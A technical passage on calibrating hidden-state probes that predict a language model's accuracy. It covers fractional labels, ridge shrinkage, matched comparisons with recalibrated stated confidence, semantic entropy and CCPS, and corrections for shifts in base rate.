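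Larger changes to the procedure matter more. Suppose a model finds the right answer 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different. The chance of at least one right answer in five samples is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, and the most common answer among many samples would almost always be right. A score of 0.4 is calibrated for one sample but far too low for either of the other procedures.

### Fitting a probe to fractional labels

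A probe can learn a probability from 0-or-1 labels because of the way the usual losses behave. Consider all the cases with a particular hidden state, and let m be the average of their labels. The expected squared error of a score p is (p − m)² plus a variance that does not depend on p, so it is smallest at p = m. The expected cross-entropy, which is another name for log loss, is

−[m · ln p + (1 − m) · ln(1 − p)]

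Its derivative is (p − m)/(p(1 − p)), which is zero at p = m. Both losses are therefore minimized by the conditional mean, the average label given the hidden state. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* proves this for the Bregman losses, a family that includes squared error.

The same argument holds for labels between 0 and 1. A training example labelled 0.7 affects the fit exactly as much as ten copies of it, seven labelled 1 and three labelled 0, each with a tenth of the weight. Kadavath and colleagues repeat a question with "known" and "not known" labels, which is therefore equivalent to using a single fractional label.

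Converting each fraction to log-odds and fitting an ordinary regression doesn't work when some fractions are 0 or 1, because their log-odds are infinite. These values occur because a language model fails some questions on every attempt and solves others every time. Economists had the same problem with participation rates in company pension plans. Papke and Wooldridge (1996), in *Econometric Methods for Fractional Response Variables*, developed a method that fits the fraction directly, with no special adjustment for 0 or 1.

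Recent work on language models uses fractional labels for several versions of expected accuracy. In *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) predicted how often a given strategy, such as majority voting, would solve a mathematics problem. They labelled each pair of problem and strategy with the share of outputs that were right, then used cross-entropy to train a small neural network on hidden states from the language model and a description of the strategy. After Platt scaling on held-out data, its predictions closely matched the observed success rates. When they replaced the hidden states with vectors from BERT, an older text model that had no part in solving the problems, choosing strategies from the predictions worked only slightly less well. Evidently, some of a model's expected accuracy can be predicted from the wording of the problem alone.

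In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) applied fractional labels to unfinished reasoning. They cut a chain of reasoning at several points and made the model give several final answers from each point. They used the share of correct answers as the label for the hidden state at the cut, because a single forced answer "can be noisy". Their probe predicts expected accuracy given the question and the reasoning so far. They were also retraining the language model, so they kept updating the probe to match it.

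For a probe that reads only the prompt, the conditional mean is the same whether each label comes from one sample or a hundred. More samples only reduce label noise, and fitting on thousands of questions already averages much of that noise away. Yang and colleagues found that probes trained with 10 samples per question did about as well as probes trained with 100. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, 10 samples gave the better Brier score, 0.086 against 0.103. Noisier labels should not help, so the gap probably reflects chance or the training settings. If the total number of samples is fixed, labeling more questions may be better than sampling each one more often.

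When a probe reads the hidden state after an answer, the choice of label changes what the probe is trained to predict. If "Glasgow" and "York" both get the label 0.7, the labels don't train the probe to distinguish them. Any probe may also fail to learn the conditional mean of its label. A linear probe may be unable to represent that mean, and there may be too few training examples to determine it.

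### What the ridge penalty does to the scale

Some researchers fit success rates with linear regression instead, which drops the sigmoid and predicts w · h + b directly. The predictions can then fall outside the range 0 to 1, so a probe might give an easy question 1.08 and a hard one −0.05. These values can still be used to rank questions, but they are not probabilities.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. Suppose that the data are centred, meaning that the researcher has subtracted the mean from each number in the hidden states x and from the labels y. Ridge regression then chooses w to minimise

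Σ (y_i − ŷ_i)² + α|w|², with ŷ_i = w · x_i

Here |w|² is the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, a probe with thousands of weights and only hundreds of training questions could usually fit every label exactly, including the noise.

The penalty has a predictable effect on calibration. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, which gives

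Σ (y_i − ŷ_i) x_i = αw

Taking the dot product of both sides with w turns x_i into ŷ_i:

Σ (y_i − ŷ_i) ŷ_i = α|w|²

Rearranging gives the slope of the line that best predicts outcomes from predictions:

slope = Σ y_i ŷ_i / Σ ŷ_i² = 1 + α|w|² / Σ ŷ_i²

The last term cannot be negative, so the slope on the training data is at least 1. Whenever there is a penalty and the predictions vary, the slope is above 1, which means the predictions are too close to the mean.

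With a single input, the least-squares weight is Σxy/Σx² and the ridge weight is Σxy/(Σx² + α). If α is a quarter of Σx², ridge regression multiplies every centred prediction by 0.8, and the slope of outcomes on predictions is 1.25. With a base rate of 0.6, questions with a prediction of 0.8 would have an average success rate of 0.85, and those with a prediction of 0.4 would have one of 0.35, so the probe is underconfident about both easy and hard questions. For logistic regression with the same penalty and an unpenalised constant, Platt scaling fitted on the training data would also stretch the log-odds or leave them unchanged.

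The slope can fall below 1 on held-out questions because some of the patterns the weights capture are accidents of the training set. On new questions, these patterns still spread the predictions out but no longer correspond to differences in the outcomes. Models that predict patients' risks can have the same problem. Collins and Riley (2020), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, note that models fitted by standard methods without a penalty tend to make predictions that are too extreme for new patients. A penalty counteracts this, and one of the right size would bring the held-out slope close to 1.

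The right penalty is hard to find with little data. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, point out that researchers have to estimate the penalty from the training data too, so it is also uncertain. According to Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *To tune or not to tune*, there is evidence that logistic regression with a ridge penalty can have highly variable calibration slopes when data are small or sparse. These studies concern clinical models, but the same reasoning applies to a probe with thousands of weights. Researchers have to measure the direction of the probe's error on new questions because they can't infer it from the fitting method.

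### A test on seven datasets

Yang and colleagues tested probes that predict expected accuracy on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, and gpt-oss-20b. The seven datasets covered factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA), mathematics (GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME) and exams (MMLU, with 57 subjects, and GPQA, with graduate-level science questions). They estimated each model's expected accuracy on each question from 100 sampled answers. Noise in this estimate adds at most 0.0025 to the average Brier score, and the amount is the same for every method.

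Yang and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each model and dataset, using cross-entropy loss. Each probe read the model's hidden states at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the layers, before the model had written anything. Small two-layer networks did no better than the linear probes. To get the model's stated confidence, they showed it the question and asked how likely it was to answer correctly. They scored the stated numbers both as given and after recalibrating them with isotonic regression fitted on the probe's training questions. The table shows Brier scores (lower is better) against expected accuracy for two of the models.

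| Dataset | gpt-oss-20b, stated | gpt-oss-20b, stated and recalibrated | gpt-oss-20b, probe | Qwen3-8B, stated | Qwen3-8B, stated and recalibrated | Qwen3-8B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.103 | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.116 |
| SimpleQA | 0.189 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.467 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| GSM8K | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| MATH-500 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.098 | 0.082 | 0.047 |
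| AIME | 0.058 | 0.055 | 0.097 | 0.409 | 0.133 | 0.058 |
| MMLU | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.109 | 0.099 |
| GPQA | 0.107 | 0.090 | 0.146 | 0.272 | 0.135 | 0.157 |

For Olmo, the probe beat both the original and the recalibrated stated confidence on all seven datasets. For Qwen3-8B, it beat the original on all seven and the recalibrated version on five. For gpt-oss-20b, the original stated confidence beat the probe on every dataset except TriviaQA and SimpleQA. After recalibration, stated confidence was better on six datasets and tied on MATH-500.

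However, the two methods had different information. gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, was prompted to reason about its confidence before giving a number, so it could have tried to solve the problem first. The probe had only the hidden states from before any reasoning. Stated confidence had its largest advantage on AIME and GPQA, where an attempt at the problem would presumably be most informative. But these are the smallest test sets, with 90 and 198 questions, so their results are the least certain.

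Some of the probe's low Brier scores are also weak evidence that it predicts accuracy well. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy was 3.1%, and giving every question a score of 0.031 would have slightly beaten the probe, as a constant score did for Qwen3-14B. The probe's scores had almost no rank correlation with expected accuracy on SimpleQA (0.03) or GPQA (−0.01), which had only 348 training questions. The correlation was 0.64 on TriviaQA, which had more than 7,000 training questions.

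### Success rates and human difficulty

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, examined whether probes detect questions that are hard for the model or hard in general. They used about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, a contest for school students. Each problem had a human difficulty rating estimated from many students' results. The researchers also sampled answers from three language models to measure each model's success rate (its expected accuracy) on each problem. They then fitted separate ridge probes to the human ratings and the success rates, using hidden states from the end of the prompt. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between predictions and targets on held-out problems, both for the probes and for a baseline based only on which words a problem contained.

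| Model | Success rate, probe | Success rate, words only | Human difficulty, probe | Human difficulty, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

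The probes ranked problems by human difficulty (0.83 to 0.87) much better than by the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). The correlation with success rate also fell as gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, although it solved more problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that difficulty for humans and difficulty for the model are distinct, and that longer reasoning makes the model's success harder to predict from its hidden states.

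The two kinds of difficulty seem to be distinct. At every level of effort, the probe for the model's success predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did. As effort increased, the correlation between that probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. But the model wrote more reasoning on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

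The labels also changed, which weakens the evidence that the hidden states contain less information about success at high effort. The success rates for gpt-oss-20b came from only five answers per problem, compared with 50 for the Qwen models. A problem the model solves 90% of the time would get five out of five 59% of the time, the same label as a problem it always solves. As a model improves and more of its success rates approach 1, more of the measured order of problems is noise. The words-only baseline fell from 0.42 to 0.25, proportionally more than the probe, even though the problems' wording was the same. Success at high effort was therefore harder to predict from the wording as well as from the hidden states. Noise also complicates the comparison with human difficulty, since ratings based on many students are much more precise than success rates based on five answers.

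A related experiment on three other sets of mathematics problems used a binary target, whether the majority vote among five answers was right. The AUROC of linear probes for gpt-oss-20b fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. A small nonlinear network still reached 0.76 at high effort, which suggests that some of the information was in a form that a weighted sum couldn't use. But when the target was the success rate on the competition problems, the nonlinear network did much worse than the linear probe at high effort (0.11 against 0.40).

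These figures all measure ranking, so they do not show whether problems with a prediction of 0.7 have a 70% success rate. Lugoloobi and colleagues also chose the strength of the ridge penalty by Spearman correlation, which does not measure how far the penalty compresses the predictions. The predictions would need a calibration test, and probably recalibration, before anyone used them as probabilities.

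### Semantic entropy, stated confidence and other targets

Some probes that researchers describe as measuring uncertainty do not predict correctness at all. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict how much a model's sampled answers disagree in meaning. To create a label, they sampled ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. If p_j is the share of the answers in group j, the semantic entropy is

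H = −Σ p_j · ln p_j

Semantic entropy is zero if all of a model's answers to a question mean the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread over more meanings. Kossen and colleagues used a threshold to label each question as high or low entropy, then trained a logistic probe to predict the label. A score of 0.8 therefore means an 80% chance that the entropy is high, not an 80% chance that an answer is wrong.

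For the question about the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, ten answers could look like this:

| Ten sampled answers | Share right | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow ten times | 1.0 | 0 |
| York ten times | 0 | 0 |
| Glasgow seven times, York three times | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| York seven times, Glasgow three times | 0.3 | 0.61 |
| Ten different cities, including Glasgow | 0.1 | 2.30 |

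The formula does not use the right answer, so a model that repeats one wrong answer ten times has the same entropy as a model that repeats the right one. Recalibration cannot separate the two cases, because it can only assign every question with zero entropy the same confidence, equal to the average accuracy on such questions.

Semantic entropy can serve as a label without anyone knowing the right answers. It can also stand in for correctness when a model's wrong answers vary from sample to sample. Kossen and colleagues found that, on familiar kinds of question, their entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. On new kinds of question, the entropy probes did better by 2 to 10 percentage points of AUROC on average, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that hidden states may represent disagreement among a model's sampled answers more directly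 than agreement with an outside reference, because disagreement is a property of the model itself. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026), entropy computed from actual samples predicted a small model's errors on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.87.

Semantic entropy works much less well when a model repeats its errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which language models often repeat with confidence. Semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and its AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. The problem gets worse when sampling is less random. *HACK* (2025) reports that Mistral models gave more wrong answers with high certainty, as measured by semantic entropy, at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

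A probe can also be trained to predict the confidence number a model will write. It could predict that number very accurately and still misjudge errors, because it would also learn the model's overconfidence. Xi and colleagues cite evidence that stated confidence reflects how readily a model commits to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

A decision may require more than a prediction of whether a model is correct, even a perfect one. Pishehvar and colleagues studied when to pass a question from a small model to a larger one, which helps only if the small model is wrong and the larger one is right. The small model answers easy questions correctly by itself, and both models fail on the hardest ones, so the benefit is greatest for questions of medium difficulty. On GSM8K, the number of steps in the reference solution barely predicted which questions would benefit (AUROC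 0.52). A calibrated probe on the small model would identify the questions that model is likely to get wrong, but the probe's score alone couldn't show which of them the larger model would get right.

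## Probes compared with other confidence estimates on the same answers

A probe is fitted to graded answers, often thousands of them, while a model's stated confidence usually hasn't been corrected in this way. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 0.9 for every answer and 70% of its answers are right, so its ECE is 0.20. A probe that learned only the base rate would give every answer 0.7 and have an ECE of zero. The probe would seem far better calibrated, but anyone with the same labels could get the same result by replacing the stated 0.9 with 0.7.

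### Giving both methods the same labels

In a fairer test, researchers recalibrate the stated confidence or token probability on the graded answers that trained the probe, then score both methods on new answers. The probe still has thousands of weights to fit, while Platt scaling, a common recalibration method, has two parameters. This difference is part of the test, which checks whether a vector of hidden-state activations contains information about errors that a single confidence number lacks.

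Recalibrating confidence scores with an increasing function doesn't change their AUROC, because it keeps their ranking the same. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to stated confidence for 22 combinations of model and task, and the slope was positive in all of them, so the rankings didn't change. Raw AUROC is therefore usually a fair way to compare a probe with stated confidence even if only the probe was fitted to labels, but raw ECE is not.

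A badly chosen recalibration function can also make the method a probe is compared with look worse than it is. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compares four functions on three kinds of confidence signal. Platt scaling had the lowest error in five of six combinations of signal and metric, isotonic regression was unstable on small calibration sets, and temperature scaling did worst overall. But temperature scaling did best in the experiment on 1,065 items described earlier, so none of these functions can be chosen by default.

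### Models that judge other models' answers

Radharapu and colleagues studied judges that read two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. A verdict counts as correct if it matches the known answer or a person's preference. The judge first writes out its reasoning, where it is instructed to express any doubt. The probe's input is the hidden state at the last token in a middle layer, so its estimate can reflect both these written doubts and anything the judge left unwritten. The probe is a linear regression without a sigmoid, fitted by minimising the Brier score, and the researchers clipped its outputs to between 0 and 1.

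They trained each probe on 4,000 verdicts from a dataset called PPE. Half came from PPE Correctness, which covers mathematics, science, coding and following instructions, and half from PPE Preference, which records people's choices between chatbot responses. They then tested the probes on other PPE verdicts and on two benchmarks not used in training, JudgeBench and RewardBench. The table shows results for four of the eight judges, with stated confidence first and the probe second.

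| Judge | ECE, PPE Correctness | ECE, PPE Preference | ECE, JudgeBench | ECE, RewardBench | AUROC, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.174 / 0.075 | 0.166 / 0.093 | 0.188 / 0.119 | 0.038 / 0.145 | 0.47 / 0.52 |
| Llama 70B | 0.131 / 0.025 | 0.121 / 0.047 | 0.145 / 0.077 | 0.045 / 0.067 | 0.58 / 0.58 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.108 / 0.028 | 0.194 / 0.077 | 0.107 / 0.059 | 0.027 / 0.106 | 0.69 / 0.71 |
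| gpt-oss-20b | 0.152 / 0.119 | 0.223 / 0.171 | 0.127 / 0.126 | 0.019 / 0.192 | 0.64 / 0.62 |

For all eight judges, the probe had a lower ECE than stated confidence on both parts of PPE and on JudgeBench, but a higher ECE on RewardBench. It also usually had a lower ECE than the agreement among ten sampled verdicts, which takes about ten times as much computation. The exceptions were Qwen 32B on PPE Preference, where agreement had an ECE of 0.065 against the probe's 0.077, and gpt-oss-20b on PPE Correctness (0.098 against 0.119).

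Radharapu and colleagues did not recalibrate the stated confidence, and the AUROC results suggest that this affected the comparison. On JudgeBench, the probe ranked right verdicts above wrong ones only slightly better than stated confidence did, with a median AUROC difference of about 0.01 over the seven judges with AUROC results. Most of the probe's lower ECE there must therefore come from a better scale, which recalibration can also give stated confidence.

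The reversal on RewardBench again occurs because Llama 8B usually states high confidence and the test is easy. The model was overconfident on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, so adding its ECE to its accuracy gives a rough estimate of its average stated confidence. The estimate is between 0.72 and 0.75 for JudgeBench and for each of the five parts of PPE Correctness, while accuracy ranged from 51% to 61%. On RewardBench, the model's accuracy was 74%, close to its usual stated confidence. The probe was trained on harder material, and its scores on RewardBench were too low.

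Recalibration would probably have removed this advantage too. If a function fitted on PPE had lowered 0.74 to about 0.56, Llama 8B's average accuracy over the parts of PPE Correctness, the result would have been about 0.18 too low on RewardBench, similar to the probe's ECE of 0.145. The raw comparison therefore unfairly favors the probe on PPE and stated confidence on RewardBench.

Radharapu and colleagues also found that fewer verdicts passed a high confidence threshold when the probe supplied the confidence, but those that passed were more often right. This is weak evidence that the probe is better at finding reliable verdicts. Lowering all of a judge's stated confidences would have a similar effect, because only its most confident verdicts would still pass. Comparing the same number of each method's most confident verdicts would avoid this problem.

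Recalibrating the stated confidence might still have left the probe with some advantage. Qwen 32B chose the correct solution to mathematics problems 96% of the time but the correct program only 67% of the time. The ECE of its stated confidence was 0.036 for mathematics and 0.233 for programs, which implies an average confidence of about 0.9 even for programs. It would have been difficult to lower the confidence for programs with a single recalibration function without also lowering it for mathematics. The probe had an ECE of 0.032 for mathematics and 0.038 for programs.

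The training loss mattered as much as the choice between a probe and stated confidence. In a separate comparison for Llama 70B, a probe trained with squared error had an ECE of 0.037 on PPE Correctness, while one trained with cross-entropy had 0.150. On RewardBench, cross-entropy had the lower ECE, at 0.065 compared with 0.120 for squared error. Both losses are minimized by accurate probabilities, so gaps this large suggest that training details strongly affected the scale of the scores. A fair comparison may therefore require recalibrating the probe as well.

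### Forecasts of news events

Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained further for forecasting. They asked it about events in the news, such as which court will hold the first hearing in a criminal case. The prompt usually includes news articles. It also explains the Brier scoring rule and tells the model to maximise its score, so the model has a clear instruction to state calibrated probabilities.

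The test set had 3,020 forecasts, ten for each of 302 questions. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.758 and 0.756. Stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 but too high above that level. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 were right 44% of the time.

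An increasing function that maps 0.93 to 0.70 and 0.75 to 0.44 could correct most of this error. Sarfati and colleagues did not try this on the forecasts. The probe ranked the forecasts no better than stated confidence did, so there is little reason to expect much of its advantage to remain after this correction.

The probe's own calibration depended on how it combined the hidden states of many tokens, a step known as pooling. Sarfati and colleagues tried three methods:

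- Mean pooling takes the plain average of the hidden states.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with larger weights for tokens whose hidden states match a learned pattern.
- Covariance pooling reduces each hidden state to two short lists of numbers, multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and averages the products over the tokens. It can therefore detect which features tend to occur together, information that an average of the hidden states loses.

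In all three cases, a linear layer turns the result into a score. Attention probes ranked the forecasts well but were persistently overconfident. Covariance probes ranked them about as well and were much better calibrated. So two probes on the same model can differ in calibration much as a probe and stated confidence do.

The researchers compared the three methods at 36 layers and seven positions in the text, 756 combinations in all. They chose a covariance probe at layer 21 and a position near the end of the reasoning. They seem to have based this choice partly on the same 3,020 forecasts used to calculate its ECE, so the reported value of 0.044 may be slightly too low.

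For two general-purpose models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, they avoided this problem by choosing the layer and pooling method on separate validation questions. They trained each probe on 11,835 answers and tested it on 2,960.

| Model and chosen probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, mean pooling | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
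| GLM-4.5-Air, attention pooling | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

Neither the probes nor the stated confidence was recalibrated. But here the probes also had a higher AUROC, which rescaling the stated confidence could not match. The reasoning that the probes read sometimes already contained a draft answer or a stated probability, so Sarfati and colleagues repeated the comparison without those cases. The evidence that the probe ranks answers better is solid for GLM-4.5-Air, where its AUROC was still 0.110 higher on the remaining 1,747 answers (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). It is inconclusive for GLM-4.7-Flash, where only 423 answers remained and the difference was 0.055 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111).

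### A matched comparison on mathematics

In an experiment on mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues recalibrated the other confidence estimates they compared with their probes. They used two versions of Qwen3-8B, the original and one they had trained with DCPO, a method that rewards a model separately for correct reasoning and for calibrated stated confidence. They fitted the probes on 3,999 problems from the MATH dataset and tested them on 580 answers to 145 problems from the AIME and AMC competitions. The probes took as input the hidden state just before the final answer.

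For the original model, the probe had a lower ECE (0.083) than the next-best method, token probability recalibrated with isotonic regression (0.270). It also had a higher AUROC (0.894) than the next-best method on ranking (0.752). The original model answered without stating a confidence, so these results don't show how the probe compares with recalibrated stated confidence.

For the DCPO model, recalibrated stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, better than the probe's 0.143. The probe ranked answers best, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for token probability, the next best. Sarfati and colleagues give the ECE difference as 0.040, with an interval from 0.009 to 0.074, but the two ECEs differ by only 0.018, so the size of the gap is unclear. They also found that recalibrated stated confidence could beat the probes on ECE for held-out MATH problems, so the move to competition problems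 does not fully explain the result.

The DCPO model is a strong baseline because its confidence had been corrected twice, once by training that rewarded good confidence statements and once by isotonic regression. The probe still had a higher AUROC, which shows that the hidden states contained information about errors that the confidence number did not.

### Measuring how easily an answer changes

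A more elaborate probe, called CCPS, measures how a model's output responds when its hidden state changes. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* proposes the method on the hypothesis that a confident answer should be harder to dislodge. For each token in the answer, CCPS takes the final-layer hidden state h and calculates the direction d in which the token's probability falls fastest. It then moves the hidden state in five equal steps:

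h_s = h + ε_s · d, with ε_s = 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20

The direction d has length 1, so ε_s is the distance moved. The language model's output layer converts each shifted state into new token probabilities. CCPS summarises the changes with 75 features, including the distance at which another token becomes the most likely. A small neural network trained on graded answers converts the features into a probability that the answer is right.

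The researchers trained CCPS on a collection of public question sets and tested it on four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using three versions of the MMLU exams. They compared it with LitCab, which trains a layer to adjust the model's output scores, and Calibration-Tuning, which fine-tunes the model to judge its own answers. Across the 12 tests, ECE ranged from 0.042 to 0.087 for CCPS, from 0.088 to 0.497 for LitCab, and from 0.082 to 0.452 for Calibration-Tuning. All three methods learn from graded answers, so labels alone don't explain CCPS's lower ECEs.

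On average, CCPS lowered ECE by about 55% and the Brier score by 21% relative to the strongest earlier method. It had the highest AUROC of the three methods in nine tests and tied for highest in one, but it had a lower AUROC than Calibration-Tuning in two tests with open-ended questions. CCPS improved both the scale and the ranking of the confidence estimates, but the reduction in Brier score is probably a better guide to its value than the larger reduction in ECE.

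Some of the other methods' ECEs are also doubtful. For any set of confidence scores, the Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE. But for Qwen2.5-32B on multiple-choice MMLU, LitCab has an ECE of 0.432, which squared is 0.187, and a Brier score of 0.159. The two figures can't both be correct for the same scores, and this is one of the tests in which CCPS appears to have its largest advantage.

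CCPS uses some of the same information as output-based confidence estimates. In an analysis of its features, the entropy of the model's original token probabilities (how spread out they are) was consistently important. Part of CCPS's success may therefore come from making better use of these probabilities.

### Before and after Platt scaling

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, recalibrated both the probes and the other confidence estimates. They wanted scores that could help decide whether to use a person's answer or a model's on tasks such as detecting deception and checking facts. For Qwen3.5-9B, they trained a linear and a nonlinear probe on the middle layer's hidden state at the last token of the finished answer.

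The probes were compared with four signals from the model's output: its stated confidence, the agreement among five sampled answers, the entropy of those answers, and a "computed confidence", which is apparently one minus the entropy. The table shows each score before and after Platt scaling.

| Score | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
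| Agreement among samples | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Entropy | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| Computed confidence | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |

Before Platt scaling, the nonlinear probe had the lowest ECE and the linear probe had the lowest Brier score. After scaling, all four output signals had a lower ECE than either probe. The linear probe still had the lowest Brier score, but its lead fell from 0.037 to 0.014 over stated confidence and from 0.057 to 0.003 over computed confidence. The 0.003 lead is small enough to be noise.

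Entropy is the clearest example of how uninformative a raw ECE may be. High entropy means low confidence, so raw entropy runs in the opposite direction to a confidence score, which presumably explains its ECE of 0.629. Platt scaling can reverse the direction with a negative slope. After scaling, entropy had a better Brier score than stated confidence or agreement among samples.

But the low ECEs after scaling are not strong evidence for the output signals. Shi and colleagues warn that an ECE calculated over pooled datasets after Platt scaling mostly measures how well the scaling function fits the pool. They recalibrated output signals from three other models with functions fitted to all the training datasets together. The pooled ECE fell to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the ECE within individual datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. In the pooled ECE, overconfidence on one dataset had cancelled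 underconfidence on another.

Trained estimators can have the same problem. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen3.5-9B to predict whether its answers were right. Its ECE was 0.093 when the datasets were pooled but 0.171 within datasets.

### How much of the advantage survives

Yang and colleagues made the broadest matched comparison, using seven datasets. Besides stated confidence, they recalibrated a version of P(True), the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether it can solve the question. The table averages the Brier scores against expected accuracy, weighting the seven datasets equally.

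| Model | Stated | Stated, recalibrated | P(True), recalibrated | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.184 | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.238 | 0.099 | 0.087 | 0.078 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.085 | 0.053 | 0.072 | 0.073 |

Recalibration shrank the probe's average advantage over stated confidence from 0.111 to 0.024 for Olmo and from 0.160 to 0.021 for Qwen3-8B. For gpt-oss-20b, an advantage of 0.012 became a disadvantage of 0.020. The probe's advantage over recalibrated P(True) for Qwen3-8B was only 0.009. Even with P(True) included in the comparison, the probe had the best Brier score in 12 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset.

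The probe also needs much less computation than stated confidence. Running it takes less than generating one token, while gpt-oss-20b has to write out some reasoning before it states its confidence. For a system that handles many questions, the probe may still be the better choice even if its scores are slightly worse. When Yang and colleagues used each score to decide how many attempts gpt-oss-20b should make at each MATH-500 problem, the two gave similar results, so the extra computation for stated confidence brought little benefit in that test.

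Most of the probes' advantage in raw ECE therefore seems to come from training on labels. In matched tests it often disappears or reverses, as it did for the DCPO model and for Qwen3.5-9B, though the probe for the original Qwen3-8B kept a large advantage over recalibrated token probability. Probes more often keep their better ranking and, with it, a modest advantage in Brier score. How much they keep depends on how well the model's own confidence already tracks its errors, and on what information the probe receives. Yang and colleagues' probes used only the question, while Xi and colleagues' probe uses the hidden state just before the answer, so it can also draw on the model's reasoning.

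## Whether calibration survives a change of questions

A probe in regular use will score questions that differ from those in its training set. They may be easier, cover another subject or be in another language. This change can make the probe miscalibrated, like the judge probes whose scores were too low on RewardBench. It often harms calibration more than it harms the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

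### When only the base rate changes

Suppose the new questions are easier, so the language model gets more of them right. Suppose also that right answers have the same distribution of hidden states as before, and so do wrong answers. Bayes' rule, written in odds, is

P(right | h) / P(wrong | h) = [P(h | right) / P(h | wrong)] × [P(right) / P(wrong)]

The first bracket has not changed. The second is the prior odds, which depend only on the base rate. If the base rate goes from π to π′, then

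new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

If a probe was fitted on answers of which 50% were right, a score of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If accuracy is 90% on the new questions, the prior odds rise from 1 to 9. The answer's odds become 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, so its score should be 13.5/14.5, or about 0.93. If the probe still outputs 0.6, the score is 33 percentage points too low.

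| Score learned at 50% accuracy | Correct score at 90% accuracy | Correct score at 10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.31 |

On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the same constant to every score (ln 9, or about 2.2, in the 90% column), so the order of the answers and the AUROC stay the same. AUROC also stays the same without the correction, because the scores of the right answers and the wrong answers have not changed.

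For a logistic probe, the correction only changes the constant b. The researcher needs only the new accuracy, which they can estimate from a small graded sample. With 100 graded answers and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of that estimate is three percentage points. An estimate one standard error too low or too high would change the score of 0.6 to 0.91 or 0.95 instead of 0.93.

### When the correction fails

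The correction assumes that the original scores were calibrated and that only the base rate has changed. If the base rate changed because the mix of questions changed, the correction makes the scores less accurate. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to questions about capital cities and 0.5 to questions about dates, and both scores are calibrated. With equal numbers of each, the base rate is 70%. On a new set with only capital cities it is 90%, but 0.9 is still the right score. The correction would multiply the odds by about 3.9 and raise the score to 0.97. Knowing the new base rate is not enough to tell which kind of change has occurred.

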